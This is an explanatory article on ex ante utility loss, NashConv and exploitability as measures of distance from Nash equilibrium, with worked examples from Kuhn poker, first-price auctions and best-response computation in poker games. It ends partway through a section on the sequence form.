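# Ex ante utility loss as a measure of how far learned game strategies are from equilibrium

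## Games with hidden information, best responses and equilibrium

Ex ante utility loss is the expected payoff that a player gives up by keeping its current strategy instead of playing a best response to the other players' strategies. "Ex ante" means that the expectation covers the whole game, before anyone has seen a card or any other private information. If the loss is zero for every player, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Researchers therefore use the loss, often under the names NashConv and exploitability, to judge programs that learn poker, auctions and other games with hidden information.

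In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn observed that the general theory of games covers poker, but that a complete analysis was then out of reach purely because it required too much computation. He therefore simplified the game until the computation was easy. In Kuhn poker, two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card from a deck of King, Queen and Jack; the third card stays face down. Player one either checks (passes) or bets a chip. If player one bets, player two either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet, and the higher card wins. If player one checks, player two can also check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet, in which case player one must fold or call. The payoff is the number of chips won or lost, two after a called bet and one otherwise.

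### Histories, information sets and strategies

The standard formal description of a game with hidden information is the extensive form. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the guide to a software library of games for research, describes it as having a finite set of players and one extra player called chance, who deals cards or rolls dice with fixed probabilities. A history is the sequence of all actions so far, including those of chance, so it records every private card. A terminal history is a finished game, and a payoff function assigns each player a number for it.

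Players in a game with hidden information do not see its full history. Suppose that player two holds the Queen and player one has just bet. Player one holds either the King or the Jack, and player two cannot tell these two possible histories apart, so together they form one information set. A strategy can depend only on the information set, because a player cannot act on information it does not have (Johanson, 2013, *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*). Player two therefore needs a single rule for both cases, even though calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King.

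A strategy gives a probability for each legal action at each of a player's information sets. In Kuhn poker, for example, a strategy might call a bet with probability one third when the player holds a Queen. The game has twelve information sets, six per player, with two actions at each, so twelve probabilities are enough to describe both players' strategies. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player.

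The theory usually assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. Formally, all histories in an information set contain the same sequence of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under this assumption, any random choice among complete plans for the game has an equivalent strategy that sets separate action probabilities at each information set, so it is enough to consider strategies of this second kind.

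### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A profile fixes the probability of every way the game can end, called a terminal history. For example, player one receives the Jack and player two the Queen with probability 1/6. If player one then bluffs by betting with probability 1/3 and player two calls with probability 1/3, this history has probability 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54, and player one's payoff is −2. Player i's expected payoff, written uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), is the sum of probability times payoff over all terminal histories, where πᵢ is player i's strategy and π₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies.

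A best response is a strategy that maximizes its player's expected utility while the other players' strategies stay fixed. The best responder knows those strategies but not the opponents' cards. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), which presents a program that searches for best responses, stresses that the search must not use the true history, because the resulting player would then act on information hidden from a best responder.

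Player two's decision when holding a Queen and facing a bet shows how a best response works. Suppose player one always bets with a King, never bets with a Queen, and bluffs with a Jack with probability b. After a bet, the chance that player one holds the Jack is b/(1 + b). Calling then earns 2(b − 1)/(1 + b) chips on average, while folding always loses one chip. Calling is the best response if b is above 1/3, folding is the best response if b is below 1/3, and both are equally good if b is exactly 1/3.

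Player one's decision with the Jack has a similar threshold. Checking and then folding to any bet loses one chip. A bluff loses two chips if player two has the King, because player two always calls with it. If player two has the Queen, the bluff wins one chip when player two folds and loses two when player two calls. If c is the probability that player two calls with the Queen, the bluff earns −1 + (1 − 3c)/2 chips on average, so it is better than checking only when c is below 1/3. Deterministic play is therefore unstable. If player one never bluffs, player two should always fold the Queen to a bet. Player one should then bluff with every Jack, so player two should always call with the Queen, and player one should stop bluffing.

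A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the others. In symbols, uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy πᵢ′. Kuhn poker has an equilibrium with b = c = 1/3. It has infinitely many others, because player one can bluff with any probability from 0 to 1/3 if it adjusts the rest of its strategy to match. Player two has only one equilibrium strategy.

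Learning programs rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers use a looser notion called an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than epsilon by changing only its own strategy. Epsilon is measured in the game's payoff units, here chips per hand, and when it is zero the equilibrium is exact.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax value

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that for such games

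max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = v.

The most that player one can secure against player two's most damaging reply equals the least to which player two can hold player one. This number, v, is the value of the game. In Kuhn poker it is −1/18 chip per hand for player one, who has the disadvantage of acting first.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent, rational or not. At an equilibrium (π₁*, π₂*), player one receives v and player two receives −v. Player two cannot gain by deviating, so any other strategy earns it −v or less against π₁*. Since the payoffs sum to zero, player one then gets v or more. If the players swap seats half of the time, the value averages out to zero and, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) put it in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information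 Games*, no opponent can do better than tie in expectation.

The argument fails with a third player, because what a deviating player loses need not go to player one. For example, in one known family of equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker, the second player can change its own strategy to move payoff between the other two, and the profile remains an equilibrium. Accordingly, in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) restrict their convergence theorems to two-player zero-sum games, and note that with more players the guarantees are less clear and an equilibrium is hard to find.

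### The test games

Most experiments use a handful of games, whose size is usually measured by the number of information sets. Kuhn poker has twelve, and Leduc poker has 936. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005) constructed Leduc poker in *Bayes' Bluff* to keep the strategic elements of full poker in a game of tractable size. The deck has two suits of three ranks. Each player receives one private card, and a betting round follows. One public card is then dealt, followed by a second betting round. A pair with the public card beats any other hand, and otherwise the higher card wins. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) still treats Leduc poker as a standard benchmark, including for language models.

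In Liar's Dice, each player rolls in secret, and the players take turns making ever higher claims about how many dice on the table show a given face. When one player challenges the last claim, they check the dice to see who loses. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with one four-sided die each, which has about 1,024 information sets. With two five-sided dice each, the game has 15.7 million. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is tic-tac-toe in which the players cannot see each other's marks and discover an occupied cell only by trying to play there. Rudolph and colleagues count about 6 million information sets in it.

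Heads-up Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game in which each player gets two private cards, five public cards are revealed in stages, and there are four betting rounds. Johanson counts 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets in the limit form, where bet sizes are fixed. The no-limit form allows bets of almost any size up to a player's whole stack, and the version used at the Annual Computer Poker Competition from 2010 has about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets.

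In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder privately knows what the item is worth to it and submits one hidden bid. The highest bidder wins, and in a first-price auction it pays what it bid. If values can be any number in a range, each bidder has infinitely many information sets, one for each value. Auctions are also not zero-sum among the bidders, so the minimax guarantee does not cover them.

### Self-play and cycling

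Self-play is the simplest way to train a strategy for any of these games. A learning program plays against a copy of itself, and after each batch of games it updates its strategy to make the actions that earned more a little more likely. Programs have learned chess and Go this way, starting with only the rules.

When a program trains against a copy of itself, its average score does not measure how close it is to equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game the two copies' payoffs cancel, so the average over both seats is always zero. A program can also score better against its earlier versions without getting closer to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a version that always plays paper beats a predecessor that always plays rock, then loses to a successor that always plays scissors, which in turn loses to a version that always plays rock. Each version beats the previous one every time, yet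 loses every round to a best response.

The problem remains with gentler updates, for example in the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; player one wins a penny from player two if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. Let x be player one's probability of showing heads minus the probability of showing tails, so that x runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and define y the same way for player two. Player one's expected payoff is then xy and player two's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players show heads or tails with equal probability.

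Suppose each player now follows the gradient of its own payoff, moving in the direction that currently increases it. Player one's lean x changes in proportion to y, and player two's lean y changes in proportion to −x. These are the equations of a rotation, so with infinitely small steps the pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium and never gets closer. With steps of a finite size c, the new leans are x + cy and y − cx, and the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + c² at every update. A step of 0.2 therefore adds 4% each time. The learners spiral outwards until one of them reaches an extreme. *Agentic Markets* (2025) plots this spiral, and *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains that it occurs because a discrete step follows the tangent and so leaves the circle.

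Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that the cycling occurs across a broad family of learners. Each learner plays the mixture that maximizes what it would have earned so far minus a penalty for extreme mixtures. In continuous time, in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even when the two players use different penalties. These learners also have vanishing regret (in hindsight no single fixed strategy would have earned them noticeably more), which is normally a sign of good learning.

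The average of the strategies over time does converge. In matching pennies, the strategies circle the equilibrium, so their average approaches it. This average is easy to compute in a small game, but Srinivasan and colleagues note that with neural networks it can require storing a lot of past data. For games with two players and two actions each, *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) shows that the average payoffs of gradient learners also approach those of some equilibrium, even when the strategies never settle. A chart of average score can therefore level off at the equilibrium value while the current strategy, the one a user would deploy, keeps cycling.

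Whether a particular run ends well is then an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learner on Leduc poker for 100,000 games. Best responses to its strategies in the two seats could gain 4.78 per game in total, slightly more than the 4.74 available against a player that picks actions uniformly at random. Rudolph and colleagues made some 7,000 training runs on five larger games and found that ordinary gradient learners in self-play, once well tuned, matched or beat algorithms designed with equilibrium guarantees in mind. They warn that five games and one tuning procedure do not settle the question. To make the comparison, they first had to write software that computes exact best responses in those games.

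The payoff of a best response depends only on the rules of the game and the profile under test, so two laboratories can compare results without playing their programs against each other. Matches against other programs are a poor substitute because they give only a relative ranking, which changes with the choice of opponents. In games with hidden information, A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A.

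## Defining the utility loss

For a strategy profile π, player i's utility loss is

ℓᵢ(π) = sup over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

The first term is the highest payoff player i could expect from any strategy while the others keep theirs, and the second is the payoff player i expects now. "Sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no strategy's payoff exceeds. In a finite game such as Kuhn poker, some strategy reaches this number, so the supremum is the maximum. In an auction there may be no such strategy. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a first-price auction in which a bidder knows that the highest rival bid is x. Any bid above x wins, but a bid closer to x always leaves more profit, so no winning bid is the best one. As the bid falls toward x, the payoff approaches the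 item's worth minus x, and the definition measures the loss from that limit.

The loss is never negative, because πᵢ is itself one of the strategies the supremum is taken over. A profile π is an ε-Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ≤ ε for every player i and every alternative πᵢ′. Since ℓᵢ(π) is the supremum of these differences over πᵢ′, the condition is equivalent to ℓᵢ(π) ≤ ε for every player. The smallest ε for which π is an ε-Nash equilibrium is therefore the largest of the players' losses.

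For an example, take the Kuhn poker equilibrium in which player one bluffs with a third of its Jacks and player two calls a bet with a third of its Queens. Player two also bluffs with a third of its Jacks after a check. Now let player two fold every Queen to a bet, and change nothing else. Player one still expects −1/18 chip per hand, because player two was indifferent between calling and folding. But player one could now do better:

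- With the Jack, it should always bluff, which raises its average payoff with that card from −5/6 to −1/2.
- With the King, it should check and then call any bet, which raises its average from 1 to 7/6.
- With the Queen, it has nothing to gain.

The three cards are equally likely, so player one's utility loss is (1/3 + 1/6 + 0)/3 = 1/6 chip per hand. Although player two is the one who left the equilibrium, player two's loss is zero, because folding the Queen is still a best response to a player who bluffs this often.

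### Where the term comes from

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) use the phrase "ex-ante utility loss" for this quantity in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, where they train neural networks to bid. They cite two papers on learning to play poker for it. Srinivasan and colleagues define the same difference and call it a player's incentive to deviate to a best response. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, by Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), instead defines the exploitability of a single strategy, which is how much worse the strategy does against its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. The two definitions can give different values for an individual player, but in two-player zero-sum games their totals across players are equal.

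Auction research already used the term "utility loss". Bosshard and colleagues use it for the utility that a bidder gives up by bidding suboptimally. They calculate it after the bidder has learned what the items are worth to it, so it is an interim loss.

### Maximum, sum and average

Each player has a loss, but researchers usually want one number per profile. Srinivasan and colleagues take the maximum loss as the profile's epsilon and measure convergence by the sum of the losses, NashConv. For two-player games with a constant total payoff, Lanctot and colleagues divide the sum by the number of players and call the result exploitability. In the Kuhn poker example, the losses are 1/6 and 0, so the maximum and the sum are both 1/6 and the average is 1/12.

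With n players, the maximum loss is at most the sum of the losses, and the sum is at most n times the maximum. All three numbers are therefore zero for the same profiles. When they are not zero, they can rank profiles differently. For example, a profile with losses of 0.10 and 0.10 has a smaller maximum but a larger sum than one with losses of 0.15 and 0.

Rudolph and colleagues describe the average in two-player zero-sum games as the expected payoff of a best responder who plays each seat half of the time. In the Kuhn poker example, a best responder earns 1/9 as player one and 1/18 as player two, which averages to 1/12.

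The literature uses the word "exploitability" for all three. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) applies it to the undivided sum and also defines an epsilon-Nash equilibrium by that sum. This test is stricter than the usual one, since two players who each lose 0.6ε pass the usual test but fail this one. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) calls the sum "total exploitability" in general and "exploitability" when the game is two-player and zero-sum. *ApproxED* (2023) notes that in two-player constant-sum games exploitability reduces to the "duality gap", which is another name for the sum. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) and Ganzfried's *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) use the word for the maximum. Ganzfried calls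 the sum the "sum gap".

In two-player games, the sum is twice the average, and several papers make it easy to confuse the two. Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as the average, but their text gives 4.78 as the exploitability of their Leduc poker learner. Their table lists 4.78 as NashConv, so by their definition the exploitability is 2.39. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports NashConv values in a section headed "CFR Exploitability in Leduc". After 500 rounds of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm, the values are 0.0636 for the two-player game and 0.1943 for the three-player game. The choice of measure also changes how the two games compare. The three-player result is about three times as far from equilibrium by the sum, but only about twice as far by the average, which is 0.0318 for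 two players and 0.0648 for three.

Other authors state their convention. Brown and colleagues report the total and note in a footnote that some earlier papers report the average. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, halve the NashConv figure from their software to get an exploitability per player. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, set out to reproduce published results. Some of the papers used exploitability and others NashConv, and some poker results were in thousandths of a blind (a forced opening bet) per hand, so Walton and Lisy had to convert everything to one scale before comparing.

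Doubling every payoff in a game doubles the utility loss. Pieroth and colleagues therefore advise against directly comparing losses in their other experiments with those in a pricing game where one firm sees the other's price before setting its own. Equilibrium payoffs in the pricing game are ten to fifteen times larger. One remedy is to divide the loss by a payoff. In the pricing game, one learned strategy for the firm that prices second loses 0.0337 against an equilibrium opponent. That firm's equilibrium payoff is about 2.27, so the relative loss is about 1.5%.

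Relative loss also has a weakness, because it depends on where the payoff scale places zero. Paying every player an extra fixed fee leaves all utility losses unchanged but shrinks the percentages. In a zero-sum game whose value is zero, the loss cannot be divided by the equilibrium payoff. Poker researchers avoid the problem by dividing by the size of the blind.

### The exploitability of a single strategy

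In a two-player zero-sum game, one can also judge a strategy without naming its opponent. The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which its worst-case payoff falls short of the value of the game, which is v for player one and −v for player two:

e(π₁) = v − min over π₂′ of u₁(π₁, π₂′)

e(π₂) = −v − min over π₁′ of u₂(π₁′, π₂).

A player's utility loss, as Brown and colleagues define it, depends on the opponent's current strategy, whereas the exploitability of the player's strategy depends on the worst that any opponent could do against it.

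Rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, shows how utility loss differs from exploitability. Suppose player one always plays rock and player two chooses uniformly at random. Every strategy earns zero on average against a uniform opponent, so player one cannot improve and its utility loss is 0. Player two also earns zero on average but would earn 1 by always playing paper, so its utility loss is 1. The exploitabilities are reversed, because always playing rock can lose every round (exploitability 1), while uniform play breaks even on average against any opponent (exploitability 0). The table adds two more profiles.

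| Player one / player two | Utility losses | Exploitabilities of the strategies | Sum of either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock / uniform | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Rock / rock | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Rock / scissors | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

The sums agree in every two-player zero-sum game. To see why, add the two utility losses:

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max over π₂′ of u₂(π₁, π₂′) − [u₁(π) + u₂(π)].

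The bracket is zero, because the payoffs cancel. Next, rewrite the exploitabilities. Since u₁ = −u₂, the lowest payoff that player one can receive with π₁ is minus the highest payoff that player two can get against it. Hence

e(π₁) = v + max over π₂′ of u₂(π₁, π₂′)

e(π₂) = −v + max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂).

Adding the two exploitabilities cancels v and leaves the same two maxima, so NashConv is the sum of the exploitabilities as well as the sum of the utility losses. (Timbers and colleagues derive it from the exploitabilities, though the last step of their printed formula lacks a minus sign.) One can therefore calculate NashConv from two best responses without knowing the value of the game. If the payoffs add up to a constant k instead of zero, NashConv is the sum of the two best-response payoffs minus k.

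The same algebra shows how the individual numbers are related:

ℓ₁ = e(π₂) + v − u₁(π)

ℓ₂ = e(π₁) − v + u₁(π).

If the players receive exactly the value of the game, each player's utility loss equals the exploitability of the opponent's strategy. This is why each player's loss matches the other's exploitability when rock is played against uniform play, and why player one had the positive loss in the Kuhn poker example. A positive loss for one player can therefore mean that the other player's strategy is weak.

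A profile's largest utility loss can differ from its largest exploitability. For rock against scissors, the largest utility loss is 2 and the largest exploitability is 1. Ganzfried first defines the exploitability of a two-player zero-sum profile as the larger of its strategies' exploitabilities, then presents the largest utility loss as the extension to more players. The table's last row shows that the extended definition can give a different number even in a two-player game. With three or more players, the minimax value no longer exists as a common reference point, which leaves only the utility losses.

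Pieroth and colleagues use another variant when they already know an equilibrium. They have the opponents play their equilibrium strategies and measure how much less the learned strategy earns than the equilibrium strategy, which they call the utility loss in equilibrium. It is easier to estimate because it requires no search for a best response, but it can miss serious faults. In rock-paper-scissors, it is zero for every strategy, including one that always plays rock.

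### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Auction theory divides a game into stages according to what a bidder knows. In *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler, 2023), a bidder at the ex ante stage knows only the probability distribution of everyone's values. At the interim stage, it also knows its own value. At the ex post stage, all bids have been submitted and the bidder can calculate its actual payoff. A player's private information, such as a value or a card, is called its type.

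The interim utility loss for a type is the best expected payoff available to that type minus its expected payoff from following the strategy. The expectation is over the other players' types, given the player's own type. Conditioning on the player's own type matters whenever types are related, as in poker, where a player who holds the King knows that the opponent doesn't. Kohring et al. and Bosshard et al. use the interim loss to define an epsilon-equilibrium of an auction, and require it to be small for every value a bidder could have.

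The ex ante loss is the average of the interim losses over the player's types. This is because a strategy can choose its action separately for each type, so the best strategy overall makes the best choice for each type. In the Kuhn poker example, player one's interim losses are 1/3 with the Jack, 0 with the Queen and 1/6 with the King, so the ex ante loss is their average, 1/6.

The ex ante loss is an average of the interim losses across a player's types, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Kohring and colleagues use the largest interim loss as an upper bound on the ex ante loss. A small ex ante loss does not guarantee a small interim loss for every type, which is why Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, call ex ante the weaker setting. For example, if a player loses a full unit under one of a thousand equally likely types and nothing under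 the others, the largest interim loss is 1 but the ex ante loss is only 0.001.

A small ex ante loss does limit how common large interim losses can be. Types with an interim loss of at least t contribute at least t times their probability to the average. Therefore

Pr(interim loss ≥ t) ≤ (ex ante loss)/t,

which is Markov's inequality. If the ex ante loss is 0.001, at most 10% of types, weighted by probability, can lose 0.01 or more. For a type with probability p, it also follows that the interim loss is at most the ex ante loss divided by p. In Kuhn poker each card has probability 1/3, so no card's interim loss can be more than three times the ex ante loss. In an auction with continuous values, each single value has probability zero, and the ex ante loss by itself sets no limit on the loss at any one of them.

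The ex ante loss has a similar gap in games with several moves, because it gives no weight to situations that never arise under the profile, even if a player would act badly in them. Pieroth and colleagues acknowledge that a Nash equilibrium can therefore rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Stricter equilibrium concepts exclude such threats, but researchers are still discussing how to define these concepts properly for continuous signals and actions, so Pieroth and colleagues use Nash equilibrium.

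The ex post loss compares a bid with the best bid in hindsight, when the other bids are known. Requiring it to be small in every case is much stricter than requiring a small ex ante loss. Pieroth and Sandholm leave it out of their study because it is a worst-case measure that does not depend on the distribution of types, so sampling from that distribution is a poor way to check it. In a first-price auction, even exact equilibrium play has a positive ex post loss, because the winner could nearly always have won with a lower bid.

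### A worked example: bidding 0.4v

Suppose two bidders compete for one item in a first-price auction, and their values are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. A bidder with value v that bids b receives v − b if it wins and zero otherwise.

If the rival bids half its value, its bid is uniform between 0 and 1/2, and a bid b in that range wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v who bids b then has an expected payoff of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore a best response to itself, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to do this. The bidder's expected payoff is v²/2 at value v, and 1/6 on average over all values. The average ex post loss in this equilibrium is 1/8. Of this, 1/12 comes from winning with a higher bid than necessary, and 1/24 comes from losing when a higher bid would have won at a profit. The interim loss is zero at every value,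 so the ex ante loss is also zero.

Now let both bidders bid 0.4v. The bidder with the higher value still wins, so a bidder with value v wins with probability v and expects

(v − 0.4v) × v = 0.6v².

The average of v² over [0, 1] is 1/3, which gives an ex ante payoff of 0.2. This is more than the 1/6 that each bidder gets in equilibrium, because both pay less. But each could get even more by deviating alone.

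To find the best response, note that the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 0.4. A bid b in this range wins with probability b/0.4 = 2.5b and has an expected payoff of 2.5b(v − b). As before, the best choice is b = v/2, provided that v/2 is no more than 0.4. For values up to 0.8, the best response therefore earns 2.5 × (v/2)² = 0.625v². For higher values, the bidder should bid 0.4, which already wins with certainty, and keep v − 0.4. Averaging over all values gives

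∫ from 0 to 0.8 of 0.625v² dv + ∫ from 0.8 to 1 of (v − 0.4) dv ≈ 0.1067 + 0.1 = 0.2067.

The ex ante utility loss is 0.2067 − 0.2 ≈ 0.0067, or exactly 1/150. Both bidders have the same loss, so the maximum and average losses are also 1/150, and NashConv is 1/75. The loss is about 3.2% of the best-response payoff, although every bid is 20% below its equilibrium level.

The interim loss at each value is the difference between the best-response payoff and 0.6v²:

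- For v up to 0.8, it is 0.625v² − 0.6v² = 0.025v², which rises to 0.016.
- For v above 0.8, it is v − 0.4 − 0.6v². The derivative, 1 − 1.2v, is zero at v = 5/6, where the loss is 5/6 − 2/5 − 5/12 = 1/60.

The largest interim loss is therefore 1/60 (about 0.0167), which is 2.5 times the ex ante loss. The interim loss falls back to zero at v = 1, where the strategy's bid of 0.4 is the best response. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an interim loss of 0.01 or more is at most 0.0067/0.01, or about 67%. The actual probability is about 31%, since the loss is that large only for values between roughly 0.632 and 0.939.

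The utility loss in equilibrium varies differently with the bidder's value v. Against a rival who bids half its value, a bid of 0.4v wins with probability 0.8v and earns 0.48v², compared with 0.5v² for the equilibrium bid. The ex ante loss is again 1/150, but the interim loss is 0.02v². This is largest at v = 1, where the interim loss against a rival who also bids 0.4 times its value is zero.

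## Computing the exact loss in finite games

Computing a player's utility loss in a finite game requires the player's current payoff and the payoff of a best response. The current payoff is a sum over terminal histories, but the best-response payoff is harder to find. At least one best response is always deterministic, meaning that it picks a single action at each information set. Trying every deterministic strategy is feasible in Kuhn poker, where each player has 2⁶ = 64, but not in Leduc poker, where each player has more than 10¹⁴⁰. The standard algorithm instead traverses the game tree once and chooses an action at each information set separately.

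### The best-response algorithm

The algorithm fixes the strategies of every player except the responder. For the responder, the opponents' actions are then random events with known probabilities, like the deal of the cards.

On the way down the tree, the program gives each history a weight, called its reach probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all chance events and opponents' actions that lead to it. The product excludes the responder's own actions because the program has yet to choose them. If the program included them using the responder's current strategy, histories that this strategy avoids would have weight zero, and the program could miss a better strategy that reaches them.

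The program then works from the end of the game back to the start:

- At a terminal history, the value is the responder's payoff times the weight.
- Where chance or an opponent acts, the value is the sum of the values of the branches. The weights already contain the probabilities.
- At each of the responder's information sets, the program adds up each action's value over all histories in the set. It picks the action with the largest total and uses it for every history there.

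The value at the start of the game is the best-response payoff. A second pass averages over the player's own action probabilities instead of taking the maximum, which gives the current payoff. The difference between the two payoffs is the utility loss. With more than two players, the procedure is the same, except that each player needs its own best response.

The method relies on perfect recall. Under perfect recall, the responder's own earlier actions scale every weight in an information set by the same factor, so they cannot change which action is best there. Perfect recall also lets the program solve later decisions before earlier ones. In Kuhn poker, player one may check and then face a bet. The program first computes whether player one should call that bet, then compares checking with betting.

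### Why one choice must cover the whole information set

Suppose the responder is player two in Kuhn poker, holds a Queen and has put in one chip. Player one holds the King or the Jack with equal probability, always bets one chip with the King, and bets with probability 2/3 with the Jack. After a bet, the weights are 1/2 for the King and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the Jack. Folding loses one chip in either case, so its weighted value is −5/6. Calling loses two chips to the King and wins two from the Jack, so its weighted value is −1 + 2/3 = −1/3. Dividing by the total weight of 5/6 gives expected payoffs of −0.4 chips for calling and −1 chip for folding, so the best response is to call.

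A faulty program might choose the best action for each history instead. It would fold against the King and call against the Jack, for an average of (−1/2 + 2/3)/(5/6) = +0.2 chips. No strategy achieves this average, because player two cannot see player one's card.

The same mistake inflates the loss for the whole game. Suppose the rest of player one's strategy is to check every Queen and, if player two then bets, to call with 2/3 of its Queens and fold its Jacks. The table gives the weighted values of player two's actions over the whole game, in eighteenths of a chip.

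| Player two's situation | Call or bet | Fold or check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, facing a bet | 4 | −2 | Call |
| King, after a check | 6 | 4 | Bet |
| Queen, facing a bet | −2 | −5 | Call |
| Queen, after a check | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Jack, facing a bet | −6 | −3 | Fold |
| Jack, after a check | −3 | −3 | Either |

The best values add up to 3, so the best-response payoff is 3/18 = 1/6 chip per hand. If player two uses its equilibrium strategy, it earns 1/18, and its utility loss is 1/9. The faulty program would put the best-response payoff at 1/3 and the loss at 5/18, which is 2.5 times the correct loss. If player one bluffed with only a third of its Jacks, the profile would be an exact equilibrium, but the faulty program would still report a loss of 1/6 for player two.

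### Speeding up the calculation in poker

The standard algorithm visits every history once, which is too slow for a large game. Heads-up limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ histories, and Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, estimate that visiting them all would take ten years at three billion per second. They made the computation practical with four changes to the algorithm, none of which affects the result.

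The main change is to walk through public states, which contain only what both players know. In poker, these are the bets and the face-up cards. At each public state, the program takes the opponent's reach probability for each hand they might hold and returns a value for each of the responder's hands. Because the opponent cannot see the responder's hand, the same probabilities apply to all of the responder's hands, and the program looks up the opponent's strategy once instead of up to 1,326 times. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

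The second change speeds up the comparison of hands at the end of a game. Comparing each of n hands with n opposing hands takes n² steps. If the program sorts the hands by strength, it can go through the list once, keeping running totals of the opponent's weaker, equal and stronger hands, which takes about n steps. It then corrects the totals for pairs of hands that share a card, since these can't occur. This was 7.7 times faster in hold'em.

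Third, the program treats situations that differ only in suit names as one, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the strategy under test plays them identically. Finally, the program splits the game into 24,570 parts that processors can solve independently. The whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

Johanson and colleagues used the method on more than three dozen strategies, including seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They report exploitability, averaged over the two seats, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. A player that always folds scores 750, and one that always raises scores 3,698. The seven programs scored between 135 and 422. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 per game. However, the researchers think an opponent is unlikely to win as much as a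 program's exploitability without fully knowing its strategy.

Exploitability did not closely match the tournament results. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had an exploitability of 300, while two versions of the program Hyperborean had 135 and 141. Both versions still lost to Rockhopper in direct play, but by only 3 and 1, and the second margin was within the statistical error.

The method was also used to test a common way of building poker programs. The full game was too large to solve, so developers solved a smaller "abstract" game that groups similar hands together and used its solution in the real game. In a toy poker game, a finer grouping had sometimes produced a more exploitable strategy. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstract games consistently gave less exploitable strategies.

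Solving an abstract game more accurately could make the strategy worse in the full game. As the solver ran, the strategy's exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, a form of overfitting. Changing the payoffs could also reduce exploitability in the full game. When the solver added 7% to the winner's payoff, the resulting strategy's exploitability there was 261, compared with 267 for the unmodified solution. The researchers suggest that the change may have hidden some errors of the abstraction. A low loss in the abstract game is therefore not enough to show that the loss is low in the full game.

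Researchers later solved limit hold'em itself to within a tiny exploitability. Johanson (2016) describes this as the first solution of any imperfect-information game that people play competitively.

### The sequence form and exp-a-spiel

Another way to organise the calculation is the sequence form, which represents a strategy as a list of numbers, one for each sequence of the player's own actions, given what the player has seen. Each number is the product of the strategy's probabilities for those actions. For example, if player one always checks a Queen and then calls a bet with probability 2/3, the entry for "check" is 1 and the entry for "check, then call" is 2/3.

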